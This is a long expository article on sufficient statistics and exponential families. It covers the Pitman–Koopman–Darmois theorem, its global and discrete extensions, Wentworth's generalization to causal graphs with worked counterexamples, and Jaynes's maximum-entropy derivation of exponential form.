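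Koopman's conclusion is local in another way, since he obtained exponential form only near each point, and these local forms need not combine into one with finitely many terms. One example is the family formed by multiplying a normal density by exp(θb(x − 1) + θ²b(x − 2) + θ³b(x − 3) + …)/Z(θ), where θ is between 0 and 1 and b is a smooth bump less than one unit wide. Near any given point at most one bump is present, so the family has exponential form with one term there, but over the whole line it needs infinitely many terms. Koopman's assumption that the densities are analytic excludes this example, because a linear relation between analytic functions that holds near one point holds along the whole interval.

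Global versions of the theorem came in the 1960s. Barankin and Maitra generalized it in 1963, and they and Brown showed that, for sufficiently regular densities, only exponential families have sufficient statistics whose dimension stays fixed at every sample size. Barndorff-Nielsen and Pedersen's *Sufficient Data Reduction and Exponential Families* (1968) covered vector observations by drawing a smooth curve through the space of possible observations and applying the one-dimensional theorem along it.

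In the extended version, D must still be less than the number of observations n, even though the data now contain more than n numbers. Suppose each observation is a pair whose first number follows a Cauchy distribution with unknown centre and whose second is noise unrelated to the centre. The n first numbers are then a sufficient statistic with D = n, which is less than the 2n numbers in the data, but the family is not exponential.

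If the summary is a single number, continuity is enough and derivatives are unnecessary. Let φ be a log-likelihood ratio and recall that φ(x) + φ(y) depends only on T(x, y). Suppose φ has the same value at two points y and z, although T(x₀, y) and T(x₀, z) differ. Between y and z, φ reaches a minimum or a maximum at some point v. Suppose it is a minimum, and let t = T(x₀, v). Dudley shows that the points can be chosen so that t lies strictly between the two outer values of T. The argument then has three steps:

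1. Move x₀ slightly, to x. By continuity there is a partner w between y and z for which T(x, w) is again t, so φ(x) + φ(w) = φ(x₀) + φ(v). Since φ(w) is at least φ(v), φ(x) is at most φ(x₀).
2. The value T(x, v) is also between the outer values, and t gives the smallest total over that range. So φ(x) + φ(v) is at least φ(x₀) + φ(v), and φ(x) is at least φ(x₀).
3. Therefore φ is constant near x₀, and since x₀ was arbitrary, it is constant everywhere.

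If at least one of two log-likelihood ratios is not constant, we can subtract a multiple of the nonconstant ratio from the other so that the difference takes equal values at two suitable points. The difference is then constant, so the exponent can have only one term.

Denny (1970), in *Cauchy's Equation and Sufficient Statistics on Arcwise Connected Spaces*, connected this case to Cauchy's equation, g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), whose only continuous solutions are straight lines through the origin. Denny replaced the right-hand side with h(f(x, y)), where f corresponds to the statistic, and required equality only almost everywhere. He showed that solving this equation is equivalent to characterizing the one-parameter exponential families with a one-number statistic, on spaces where a continuous path joins any two points.

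The table compares the assumptions.

| Result | Densities | Statistic | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman | Analytic | Continuous, one component per parameter | Exponential form near each point |
| Dynkin, with the repair by Tan | Continuous derivative except at countably many points | Any | Exponential if the rank is finite |
| Brown; Barndorff-Nielsen and Pedersen | Bounded, continuous derivatives | Continuous, D less than n, sufficient without exceptions | At most D terms |
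| One-number case in Dudley | Continuous | Continuous, sufficient without exceptions | One term |
| Hipp | Positive, no smoothness | One number, locally Lipschitz | Exponential |

Hipp's conditions on the densities are the weakest in the table, and he pays for them with a stronger condition on the statistic.

### Whole-number data

No smoothness condition can help when the data are whole numbers, because their possible values are isolated points, so every function of them is continuous and none has a derivative. The prime-power code that turned 2, 0 and 3 into 500 works for any sample of counts, so a single whole number is a sufficient statistic for every model and every sample size.

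Jeffreys (1960), in *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem*, adapted the theorem to discrete observations, discrete parameters or both. He replaced derivatives with finite changes from one permitted value to another, but still had to assume that certain equations have solutions. Without some such assumption, the prime-power code would be a counterexample.

Erling Andersen published a version of the theorem for discrete sample spaces in 1970. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, studied which samples a statistic can merge rather than how many components it has. He considered distributions on a countable set that give every value positive probability. If they do not form an exponential family, there is a single infinite product set of samples on which every sufficient statistic for n observations is one-to-one up to reordering, so it can discard only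 the order. A product set contains all the samples whose first observation comes from one list of values, whose second comes from another list, and so on.

The Poisson distribution is exponential, and the sum of the observations is a sufficient statistic. Four counts with a sum of 10 could be any of 286 ordered samples, which the sum does not distinguish. By contrast, if the probability of the whole number x is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), the likelihood determines every observation, as it does for the ordinary Cauchy distribution. Denny's product set can therefore contain all possible samples.

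If only finitely many values are possible, and all have positive probability, the family is always exponential. The exponent can be written with one term for each value except the last, with g equal to 1 when the reading has that value and 0 otherwise. A sensor that records 256 levels therefore has a sufficient statistic of 255 counts at every sample size, whatever produced the signal. Rounding Cauchy readings to 256 levels also gives an exponential family, although 255 terms is a lot for a distribution with one unknown centre. For such data, the number of terms the family needs matters more than whether it is exponential.

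Lauritzen's *General Exponential Models for Discrete Observations* (1974) widened the class of models instead, defining them by the algebra of their sufficient statistics. It used commutative semigroups, which are sets with a rule for combining members where neither order nor grouping matters. Addition is such a rule, and so is taking the larger of two numbers, which is how the summaries of two uniform samples combine.

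### Diaconis's paradox

In *Sufficiency as Statistical Symmetry*, a paper from a 1988 symposium, the statistician Persi Diaconis contrasts the narrow class of exponential families with the much richer models that statisticians use. He argues that statistics must reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers to be useful, and that the theorem seems to make this impossible "unless nature follows highly specialized laws which no one really believes". *Sufficient statistic paradox*, a blog post that quotes the passage, gives two solutions that Diaconis suggested, which are to let the summary grow with the data or to keep approximately all the information.

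A sufficient statistic that grows with the sample can still be small in practice. Suppose each reading is a count from one of two Poisson sources, chosen by a fair coin, with averages θ and 2θ. These distributions do not form an exponential family, so no sufficient statistic can discard much more of the data than the sorted sample does. But if θ is 2, a million readings will rarely include a count above 18, so a table of how often each value from 0 to 18 occurred gives the sorted sample in 19 numbers. Ten times as much data would add a row or two to the table.

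Knowing that θ is within 0.1 of zero also helps in the Laplace example. When θ is 0, about 95,000 of a million readings fall between −0.1 and 0.1, and two counts are enough for all the others. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the number of components that a smooth statistic needs over all samples, including those in which every reading lands in that interval.

The blog post adds a warning that also applies to exponential families. A statistic is sufficient only if the model is right, and it cannot show whether it is. Someone who assumed a normal distribution and kept only the sum, 12, and the sum of squares, 50, cannot tell whether the data were {1, 2, 3, 6} or {0, 3, 4, 5}, or whether a heavy-tailed distribution would have fitted better.

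The theorem doesn't limit how small a summary that loses a little information can be. For example, the median of 100,000 Cauchy readings is a single number, but it locates the centre about as precisely as an estimate that uses all the information in 81,000 readings.

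## The theorem extended to sparse causal graphs

In the classical proof, the log-likelihood ratio of a sample is the sum φ_θ(x₁) + … + φ_θ(xₙ). It has one term per observation because the observations are independent, and every term is the same function because the observations are identically distributed. In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth drops both assumptions, first letting each variable have its own distribution and then letting the variables influence one another along the arrows of a causal graph. These weaker assumptions allow a limited set of exception variables, which can depend on θ in any way. A third theorem assumes identical distributions again and has no exception variables.

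As in the classical theorem, all the densities must be positive on the same range and the summary must be smooth. The post omits the first condition, and Wentworth accepted the correction when a reader brought up the uniform distributions.

### Independent variables with different distributions

Suppose that x₁, …, xₙ are independent given θ and that xᵢ has density pᵢ(xᵢ | θ). Wentworth suggests picturing scientists who estimate some physical constants from many different experiments. By his theorem, a sufficient statistic with D components exists only if

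p(x | θ) = exp(f(θ) · Σ_{i∉E} gᵢ(xᵢ)) · Π_{i∉E} pᵢ(xᵢ | θ₀) · Π_{i∈E} pᵢ(xᵢ | θ) / Z(θ)

Here E is the set of at most D exception variables, and a sum or product over i∉E runs over all the other variables. As in the classical proof, θ₀ is a fixed reference value and the factors pᵢ(xᵢ | θ₀) correspond to h(x). The lists f(θ) and gᵢ(xᵢ) have at most D numbers each. Each variable can have its own function gᵢ, whereas an exponential family has a single g for all observations.

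For example, suppose five instruments measure a length θ. Four have normal errors with known standard deviations σ₁ to σ₄, and the fifth has Cauchy errors. Two numbers are sufficient, the sum of xᵢ/σᵢ² over the four normal instruments and the reading x₅. The formula holds with x₅ as the only variable in E, f(θ) = θ and gᵢ(xᵢ) = xᵢ/σᵢ². A thousand more normal instruments would only add terms to the sum, but a second Cauchy instrument would add a number to the summary and a variable to E.

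### The Additive Summary Equation

All three theorems rest on one lemma about sums. The density is a product of factors, one for each variable. Let φᵢ be the logarithm of factor i at θ minus its logarithm at θ₀. Wentworth starts from the posterior, which one can compute from any sufficient statistic, and converts it to log-odds against θ₀ so that the normalizing constant cancels. After he subtracts the prior, what remains is

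φ₁(x) + … + φₙ(x) = ζ(T(x))

Both sides are lists with one entry for each value of θ. Wentworth calls this an Additive Summary Equation, and it is useful when each φᵢ involves only a few of the variables. Two variables are neighbours if some term φᵢ involves both, and every variable counts as its own neighbour. If the variables are independent, φᵢ involves only xᵢ, so each variable's only neighbour is itself.

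The proof uses a matrix of the total's partial derivatives with respect to the data, with one row for each value of θ and one column for each variable. Because T has only D components, the rank of this matrix is at most D for every x, as in the classical proof.

1. Choose a point x⁰ at which the rank is greatest, and call that rank r. It is at most D.
2. Choose r variables whose columns at x⁰ are linearly independent, and call this set B. Their columns span a space S of dimension r, and every other column at x⁰ lies in S.
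3. The columns of B depend only on the neighbours of B. Hold those neighbours at their values in x⁰ and move all the other variables freely. The columns of B do not change, so they still span S. If any other column left S, the rank would rise above r, which is impossible. So every column stays in S.
4. Travel from x⁰ to an arbitrary point x in two legs, moving the free variables first and the held variables second. On the first leg every slope lies in S, so the total change on that leg lies in S too.

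Now choose a basis f₁(θ), …, f_r(θ) for S, and let P be a projection onto S, which leaves everything in S unchanged. Since the change on the first leg lies in S, applying P to it makes no difference, and we can apply P to each term's share separately. What happens to a term depends on the variables in it:

- A term with only free variables changes only on the first leg. Its share becomes P(φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x⁰)), which is a combination of the basis functions and so has the form f(θ) · gᵢ(x).
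- A term with only held variables changes only on the second leg, and it contributes φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x⁰) without any projection.
- A term that mixes held and free variables changes on both legs. The projection alters the part from the first leg, so the term becomes a new function φᵢ*, which contains the same variables as φᵢ but may depend on θ differently.

Adding everything up gives the lemma. The total is f(θ) · Σgᵢ(x), summed over the terms with only free variables, plus one function for each remaining term (the exceptions), plus a constant c(θ).

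When the variables are independent, each term contains a single variable, so no term can mix held and free variables. The held variables are the set B, so there are at most D exceptions, and exponentiating gives the first theorem. Wentworth's statement of the lemma also keeps φᵢ unchanged for the mixed terms. His last step drops the projected part of those terms, which makes a difference on a causal graph.

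### The gap between D and 2D

The first theorem assumes a summary with D components and derives a form for the density. Conversely, for any density of that form, the values of the exception variables together with the sum of the gᵢ are a sufficient statistic, but this statistic may have D + D = 2D components.

The five instruments show how the extra numbers arise. The columns of the four normal instruments are all multiples of one another, so at D = 2 the set B must consist of x₅ and one normal instrument, say x₁. The proof then treats both as exceptions and gives a two-dimensional space S. Storing x₁, x₅ and two sums takes four numbers, although two are enough. Wentworth considers the difference unimportant when n is much larger than D.

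For independent variables, we can close the gap entirely. The greatest rank r is the largest number of linearly independent columns we can get by choosing a value for each variable. Richard Rado proved in 1942 that, for some group of the variables, this maximum equals the number of variables outside the group plus the dimension of the space spanned by all the group's possible columns. We take the variables outside the group as the exceptions and this space as S. The number of exceptions plus the number of terms in the exponent is then r, which is at most D. For the instruments, the group is the four normal ones, whose columns span one dimension, and one variable is left over, so r = 2.

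Independent variables therefore have a smooth D-number summary exactly when their density has Wentworth's form with at most D exceptions and exponent terms in total.

### Variables on a causal graph

Wentworth's most general theorem has one factor for each variable given its parents. If pa(i) stands for the parents of variable i, a D-component sufficient statistic exists only if

p(x | θ) = exp(f(θ) · Σ_{i∉E} gᵢ(xᵢ, x_pa(i))) · Π_{i∉E} p(xᵢ | x_pa(i), θ₀) · Π_{i∈E} p(xᵢ | x_pa(i), θ) / Z(θ)

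The intended application is a complicated physical system that someone observes only once, estimating its parameters as it runs. Each gᵢ now involves a variable and its parents, and there can be many more exceptions than before.

Two variables appear in the same factor if one is a parent of the other or if they are parents of the same child. The neighbours of a variable are therefore the variable itself and its Markov blanket. The proof fixes the neighbours of B, and the exceptions are all the factors that contain a fixed variable, namely the factors of the fixed variables and of their children. So E consists of at most D variables, their Markov blankets, and the children of everything in those blankets.

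In the river system from the beginning, suppose B is the level of the lake. Its blanket is the river and the outlet, and neither has further children, so the exceptions are the lake, the river and the outlet, but not the two streams.

Wentworth puts the number of exceptions below k²D if each blanket has at most k variables. A direct count for one variable in B gives 1 for the variable itself, up to k for its blanket, and up to k − 1 further children for each member of the blanket, since the member's own blanket already includes the variable in B. The total is at most k² + 1, which is one more than Wentworth's figure, but the difference has no practical importance. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → …, where k is 2, the exceptions around X₅ are X₄, X₅, X₆ and X₇.

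His illustration is a circuit of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1 and can be combined to carry out any computation. If each gate has two inputs and feeds two other gates, its blanket has two parents, two children and one further parent for each child, so k = 6 and the bound is 36D. The true number is smaller, because the gate and its blanket are 7 variables with at most 8 other children, making at most 15 variables for each variable in B. With a ten-number summary and a million gates, at most 150 variables would be exceptions. The theorem needs continuous variables with positive densities, so it does not apply to logic gates, whose outputs are whole numbers fixed by their inputs. The circuit only illustrates how few exceptions a realistic pattern of connections allows.

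For the theorem, sparse Markov blankets matter more than sparse edges. In the river system with a variable for regional rainfall, few pairs of variables share an edge, but rainfall is a parent of every point on the river and so belongs to every point's blanket. Whichever variable B contains, every variable becomes an exception and the theorem is vacuous.

Wentworth expects most variables in large physical systems to take exponential form whenever a short summary exists, and expects the proofs to extend to approximate summaries.

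### A test on a Gaussian chain

Take ten variables with joint density

p(x | θ) = exp(−½Σxᵢ² + θΣxᵢxᵢ₊₁) / Z(θ)

where θ is between −½ and ½. If θ is positive, adjacent variables tend to have the same sign. This is an exponential family with one term, and the sum of the nine products xᵢxᵢ₊₁ is sufficient, so D = 1.

The same density belongs to the causal graph X₁ → X₂ → … → X₁₀. To find the factors, integrate out the later variables one at a time, starting from X₁₀. Given xᵢ₋₁, the variable xᵢ is normal with mean θxᵢ₋₁/aᵢ and variance 1/aᵢ, where a₁₀ = 1 and aᵢ = 1 − θ²/aᵢ₊₁. Its logarithm is

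ln p(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₁, θ) = −½aᵢxᵢ² + θxᵢ₋₁xᵢ − θ²xᵢ₋₁²/(2aᵢ) + ½ln(aᵢ/2π)

The third term makes the conditional density integrate to one for every xᵢ₋₁. It depends on both θ and the data, but its dependence on θ cancels in the joint density. The factor for xᵢ₋₁ contains −½aᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁², and since aᵢ₋₁ + θ²/aᵢ = 1, the two terms add up to −½xᵢ₋₁².

Now follow the proof with X₅ as the variable in B. The held variables are x₄, x₅ and x₆, and the exceptions are the factors for x₄, x₅, x₆ and x₇. With θ₀ = 0, the logarithms of the other six factors add up to

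θ(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₇x₈ + x₈x₉ + x₉x₁₀) + θ²x₃²/(2a₄) − θ²x₇²/(2a₈) + constant

These six factors do not have the form that Wentworth's proof gives them, because in that form one function of θ would multiply the entire expression, apart from the constant. When θ rises from 0.3 to 0.4, a₄ falls from 0.9 (to three decimals) to 0.8 and the coefficient of x₃² doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, but the coefficient of the products rises by only a third.

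The two squares lie on the boundary between the exceptions and the rest. The exception factors contain the same squares with opposite signs, so it is natural to move them there. This multiplies the factor for x₄ by exp(θ²x₃²/(2a₄)) and the factor for x₇ by exp(−θ²x₇²/(2a₈)), and the remaining six factors then depend on θ only through a single sum. The altered factor for x₄ is no longer a conditional probability density, because its integral over x₄ now depends on x₃, but it is still a positive function of x₃, x₄ and θ, which the lemma allows for mixed terms.

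The chain is still consistent with the theorem as worded, because the formula holds without exception if f(θ) = θ and gᵢ = xᵢ₋₁xᵢ. However, the proof does not produce this solution.

This example also widens the gap in the converse. A summary built from the proof's exceptions would need one sum and every variable that appears in the exceptions' factors, x₃ to x₇. That makes six numbers, when one is enough.

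### Why the exception factors must be arbitrary functions

The wording also fails for a chain of noisy copies. Let x₂₀ follow a Cauchy distribution with unknown centre θ. Let x₁₉ be x₂₀ plus independent Cauchy noise, let x₁₈ be x₁₉ plus more such noise, and so on down to x₁. Only x₂₀ depends directly on θ, so x₂₀ is sufficient and D = 1.

If the arrows run from X₂₀ down to X₁, one of the twenty factors depends on θ, and it is the only exception. But a reversed Markov chain is still a Markov chain, so the same joint density also factors along X₁ → X₂ → … → X₂₀. The theorem assumes only that the density factors over the graph, so the arrows need not follow the order in which the data arose.

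In this reversed graph every factor depends on θ. Let Lᵢ(xᵢ) be the log-likelihood ratio of θ to θ₀ given xᵢ alone. By Bayes' rule, the term for factor i is

φᵢ = Lᵢ(xᵢ) − Lᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)

with only L₁(x₁) for the first factor. The sum telescopes to L₂₀(x₂₀), as it should.

Suppose that some of the factors are not exceptions, and let i be the highest-numbered of them. Factor i is then the only non-exceptional factor that contains xᵢ. With the other variables held constant, Wentworth's formula requires Lᵢ(xᵢ) to equal f(θ) · g(xᵢ) plus something that does not depend on xᵢ. But a sum of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, so xᵢ follows a Cauchy distribution with centre θ, and no finite number of terms reproduces its log-likelihood ratios. All twenty factors would therefore have to be exceptions, but the theorem allows only four. Lengthening the chain makes the mismatch arbitrarily large.

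The theorem is correct if the exception factors can be arbitrary positive functions of θ and the variables in the original factors. The lemma proves this version, with the same set E and the same bounds on its size. In the reversed chain, the factor for x₂₀ can then include all of L₂₀(x₂₀), and no other factor needs to depend on θ.

This changes what the theorem implies about individual variables. In the reversed chain the total depends only on x₂₀, so B is x₂₀ alone and E consists of x₁₉ and x₂₀. The other eighteen variables are outside E, but their individual factors are still not exponential in θ. Exponential form is a property of the joint density, in which the terms linking these variables to θ have cancelled or combined into a short sum, so fitting the conditional densities one at a time would not reveal it.

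### Lang's formal version

In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik, Leon and Lawrence restate the theorem to cover undirected graphs as well as causal ones. Leon Lang wrote the proof in 2023. They assume the density is a product of positive factors ψᵢ, each of which depends on θ and a small set Nᵢ of variables. On a causal graph, each variable has one factor, and Nᵢ consists of the variable and its parents.

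An undirected graph, or Markov random field, has links without arrows, and each variable is independent of all the others given those it is linked to. The factors there belong to the maximal cliques, groups in which every variable has a link to every other and to which one can add no further variable. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem guarantees that a positive density has such factors. In this setting the conclusion is

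p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(U(θ) · Σ_{i∉E} gᵢ(x_{Nᵢ})) · Π_{i∈E} ψᵢ(x_{Nᵢ} | θ) / Z(θ)

where U(θ) plays the part of f(θ), h contains only variables from the non-exceptional factors, and E is a set of factors that is "reasonably 'small'".

Undirected factors avoid the difficulty with the Gaussian chain. The chain's cliques are the pairs of adjacent variables, and the factor for each pair can be exp(θxᵢxᵢ₊₁) times something that does not involve θ. These factors need not integrate to one, so the only normalizer is the overall Z(θ). If we hold x₄, x₅ and x₆ as before, the part of the remaining factors' exponent that depends on θ is θ(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₇x₈ + x₈x₉ + x₉x₁₀), which is a single function of θ times a sum.

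However, the factors of an undirected graph are not unique. The density stays the same if we multiply one factor by a positive function of θ and a variable it contains, and divide another factor containing that variable by the same function. The conditional densities of the reversed Cauchy chain are therefore valid factors for its undirected graph. The formula uses the original ψᵢ for the exceptions, so with these factors it fails for the same reason as Wentworth's.

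Erik and colleagues call their statement almost formal and note that some regularity conditions still need clarifying. Smoothness conditions would not exclude the counterexample, because its densities are positive and infinitely differentiable everywhere. The statement needs to allow a choice of factors instead. For any density with a summary of D numbers, some way of splitting it over the same sets Nᵢ makes the formula true, but not every way does.

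### How symmetry removes exceptions

The third theorem again concerns independent variables that all follow one distribution, with D less than n. Since at most D variables are exceptions, at least one, say x₁, is not. Its density is proportional to p(x | θ₀) · exp(f(θ) · g₁(x)), and every other variable has the same density. So all of them have exponential form with the same function g₁, and E is empty.

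Wentworth derives this by swapping an exception with x₁ in the joint density, which requires the symmetry assumption, and integrating out the other variables. If D were equal to n, every variable could be an exception, leaving none to swap with. He notes that the theorem is usually stated for an infinite sequence of observations, while this version applies to a finite sample. Koopman and Dynkin already had results for samples of a fixed size.

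Wentworth mentions time-symmetric Markov chains, whose distribution is unchanged when every variable moves one step along, as another case, but he proves only the independent case. The lemma also proves the chain case. Let q(x, y) be the logarithm of the transition density from x to y at θ, minus its logarithm at θ₀. By symmetry, q is the same function at every step.

The set B contains at most D variables, and the proof holds these and the variables on either side of them. If the chain has more than 5D + 2 variables, at least three consecutive variables are therefore free. Call their values w, x and y. Then:

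1. The column for the middle variable is the slope of q(w, x) + q(x, y) with respect to x. By the lemma it lies in S for all values of w, x and y.
2. Differentiating again with respect to y removes the first term, so the mixed derivative of q(x, y) also lies in S.
3. Integrating twice shows that q(x, y) is something in S plus a function of x plus a function of y.
4. Substituting this back into step 1 shows that the slopes of those two functions add up to something in S. So the functions are negatives of each other, apart from a constant and a part in S.

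The result is

q(x, y) = f(θ) · g(x, y) + u_θ(x) − u_θ(y) + c(θ)

where u_θ can be any function. In the Gaussian chain, far from the end, f(θ) = θ, g(x, y) = xy and u_θ(x) = −θ²x²/(2a), with a the value that aᵢ settles down to.

When we add up the steps, the u_θ terms from neighboring steps cancel, except at the two ends. The sum of g over the steps, together with the first and last values, is therefore a sufficient statistic with at most D + 2 components for a chain of any length. Because of the symmetry, the only exceptions are at the ends of the chain. Wentworth hopes that a similar approach will work for causal models written as recursive programs, since each recursive call repeats the same structure.

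### Summaries that grow slowly

A reader asked Wentworth about summaries whose size grows logarithmically with the size of the data. He answered that the theorems still apply, because such a summary eventually becomes smaller than the data and each theorem concerns a single value of n.

For independent variables with one distribution, growth of this kind is impossible, because the classical theorem applies if the summary is smaller than the data at even one sample size. The smallest smooth summary either stops growing or grows as fast as the data.

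When variables have different distributions, the dimension of the summary can grow slowly with the number of variables. Wentworth's example is measuring a car's wheels, axle length, number of gears and engine volume. Most new measurements provide the same kind of information as earlier ones, but occasionally one provides a new kind and the summary needs another component.

As a numerical example, suppose an instrument with normal errors measures a first constant once, a second constant twice, a third four times, and so on. After a million readings it has reached the twentieth constant, and twenty sums are sufficient. The theorem then applies with D = 20, so at most twenty of the million variables can be exceptions, though in this case none are. Both f(θ) and the summary gain an entry with each new constant.

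On a graph, the important quantity is the number of exceptions relative to n. If D grows as the square root of n, a chain of 10,000 variables has D = 100 and at most 400 exceptions, or 4 per cent of the total. At a million variables the limit is 0.4 per cent. In the NAND pattern of connections, the limits are 15 and 1.5 per cent. But if the summary gains one component for every ten variables, the limit in that pattern is 15D = 1.5n, which does not rule out every variable being an exception, however large the system becomes.

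## The view that exponential form comes from maximum entropy

Both theorems assume a low-dimensional sufficient statistic and conclude that the distributions have exponential form. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the same form from maximum entropy, an approach Wentworth also draws on in his theory of abstraction. For Jaynes and his successors, an exponential family is what we get when we fix the averages of a few quantities and assume nothing else.

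### Fixing a few averages

Claude Shannon's entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves us about the outcome:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The entropy of a die roll is zero if one face is certain and ln 6, or about 1.79, if all six are equally likely. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed that someone who knows only some averages should use the distribution with the greatest entropy among those with these averages. He called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information".

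Suppose we know the averages a₁, …, a_m of the functions g₁, …, g_m. Lagrange's method for constrained maximization adds a multiple of each constraint to the entropy:

−Σ p(x) ln p(x) + λ₀(Σ p(x) − 1) + Σⱼ λⱼ(Σ p(x)gⱼ(x) − aⱼ)

Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives −ln p(x) − 1 + λ₀ + λ·g(x) = 0, and therefore

p(x) = exp(λ·g(x)) / Z(λ)

This is the exponential form with f = λ and h = 1. To get another h, we maximize the relative entropy −Σ p ln(p/h), with h as the reference distribution. For example, for a count with a fixed average, h = 1 gives a geometric distribution and h(x) = 1/x! gives a Poisson distribution.

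The solution is a true maximum. Let q be any other distribution with the same averages. Since ln p(x) is a constant plus λ·g(x), it has the same average under q as under p, and so

H(p) − H(q) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if q = p. The argument needs a finite Z. If we fix only the mean of a quantity that can take any real value, Z is infinite and no distribution has maximum entropy.

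### Jaynes's die

*The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, from the Predictive Science Lab, traces the standard example to lectures that Jaynes gave at Brandeis University in 1962. A die has been thrown many times, and we are told only that the average was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next throw.

With one constraint, the probability of face k is e^(λk)/Z. If r stands for e^λ, the average is 4.5 when

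1.5r⁵ + 0.5r⁴ − 0.5r³ − 1.5r² − 2.5r − 3.5 = 0

The only positive solution is r = 1.449, so λ = 0.371 and each face is 1.449 times as likely as the face numbered one lower. The table compares this distribution with two others that average 4.5. In one, the probabilities rise linearly with the face number. The other is the distribution of a single die among ten fair dice whose total is 45.

| Face | Maximum entropy | Straight line | One of ten dice |
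|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.247 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 | 0.334 |
| Entropy | 1.614 | 1.595 | 1.612 |

The straight line's entropy H is only 0.018 lower, but the number of sequences of n throws with given face frequencies grows roughly as exp(nH). For 10,000 throws, about 10⁷⁹ times as many sequences have the maximum entropy frequencies as have the straight-line frequencies.

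### Constraints as statistics and multipliers as parameters

As the average varies, λ varies with it, and the solutions form an exponential family. The sums of the constrained quantities are therefore sufficient, and the multipliers are the natural parameters. For the die, the total number of spots is sufficient for λ.

*Exponential Families and Hybridity* (2005), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, shows that the likelihood is greatest where the expected value of each g equals its observed average. So once we have chosen the functions g, Jaynes's method gives the same answer as maximum likelihood within the family.

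Each multiplier λⱼ also determines how the maximum entropy responds to its constraint. If we raise the average aⱼ slightly, the maximum entropy changes by −λⱼ times the increase. For the die, raising the average from 4.5 to 4.6 lowers the maximum entropy by about 0.04.

### Energy, volume and particle number

Now let x be the microscopic state of a gas and fix only its average energy. The maximum-entropy distribution is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−βE). Here β = 1/(kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Energy is the statistic and −β is the natural parameter.

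A molecule's kinetic energy is half its mass times its squared speed, so each component of its velocity is normal with mean zero and variance kT/mass. For nitrogen at 300 kelvin, the standard deviation is about 300 metres per second. The likelihood ratio of two temperatures depends on the velocities only through the total kinetic energy, so this total is sufficient for the temperature however many molecules there are, as we expect from the classical theorem.

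If the gas can also exchange volume and particles with its surroundings, we fix the averages of the volume V and the particle number N as well, and the probability becomes proportional to

exp(−βE − βPV + βμN)

The new multipliers contain the pressure P and the chemical potential μ, which measures how readily the surroundings give up particles. The natural parameters are therefore −β, −βP and βμ. In practice at least one of energy, volume and particle number stays fixed, because otherwise the size of the sample would be undetermined.

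*Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (Balsubramani, 2025) extends this correspondence to every exponential family. It defines a dimensionless internal energy U, the average of −λ·g(x), and a free energy F = −ln Z, so that U = F + H. Its version of the first law splits any small change in U into heat (the change in entropy) and work (the change in free energy). Painting one more spot on every face of Jaynes's die raises the average from 4.5 to 5.5 but leaves the probabilities and the entropy the same, so the change is all work. Loading the die to raise the average to 4.6 instead changes the probabilities, and the lost entropy counts as heat. Painting the spots is like slowly compressing an insulated gas, and loading the die is like cooling the gas at a fixed volume.

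The second law becomes an upper bound on the change in F. When λ changes, F changes by no more than the average change in U, averaged over the starting distribution. Balsubramani first averages over the reference distribution, which is correct only if λ starts at zero. If a fair die (λ = 0) becomes Jaynes's loaded die, F changes by −1.49 and the average of U changes by −1.30. The difference, 0.19, is the relative entropy of the fair die with respect to the loaded one.

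### A small system in contact with a large one

Long before Jaynes, physicists derived the Boltzmann distribution without appealing to anyone's ignorance. Shalizi sets out the derivation in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006).

1. Take a small system and a large environment whose combined energy is fixed at E, and suppose that all their joint states are equally probable.
2. The probability that the small system is in a particular state with energy ε is proportional to the number of environment states with energy E − ε. Write that number as exp(S(E − ε)).
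3. Since ε is tiny compared with E, S(E − ε) is close to S(E) − βε, where β is the slope of S at E.
4. The probability is therefore proportional to exp(−βε).

The inverse temperature is thus a property of the environment. It measures how quickly the environment loses available states as it gives up energy.

The ten dice in the table work the same way, with one die as the system and the other nine as the environment. If the first die shows 1, the others must total 44, which they can do in 39,303 ways. If it shows 6, they must total 39, which they can do in 277,464 ways. Even with only nine dice in the environment, each probability is within 0.014 of Jaynes's, and the gap shrinks as we add dice.

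This derivation gives the exponential form only approximately, and it needs physical premises: a conserved quantity that adds up over the parts, an environment much larger than the system, and equally probable joint states. Jaynes's derivation is exact and needs none of these premises, but it assumes that we should maximize entropy.

### How the argument differs from the classical theorem

The classical theorem starts from a family of distributions and a short summary that is sufficient for all of them. It concludes that the family is exponential, and its proof derives the functions g. Jaynes instead starts from chosen functions g and their averages, and derives a single distribution. We get a family with a short sufficient summary only when we then let the averages vary.

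Jaynes's argument therefore can't show that any particular distribution is unlikely to occur, because every positive distribution maximizes entropy under some constraint. If we require ln(1 + x²) to average ln 4, the solution is the Cauchy distribution centred at zero. Changing the required average gives densities proportional to (1 + x²)^λ, whose tails are thicker or thinner but whose centre is still zero. This constraint therefore never produces the Cauchy family with an unknown centre, which has no short summary. More generally, Shalizi points out that constraining the logarithm of a chosen density usually leads to the wrong family.

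The two arguments also lead to different predictions after new information. Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, compares someone who maximizes entropy with someone who assumes that the average is sufficient. If 10,000 throws of a die averaged 4.5, and we later learn that their squares averaged 20.5, every throw must have been a four or a five. If we maximize entropy again with this new constraint, we give those two faces a probability of one half each. But if we have assumed that the average is sufficient, the new information cannot change our prediction for the next throw, and we must still give a six a probability of 35 per cent.

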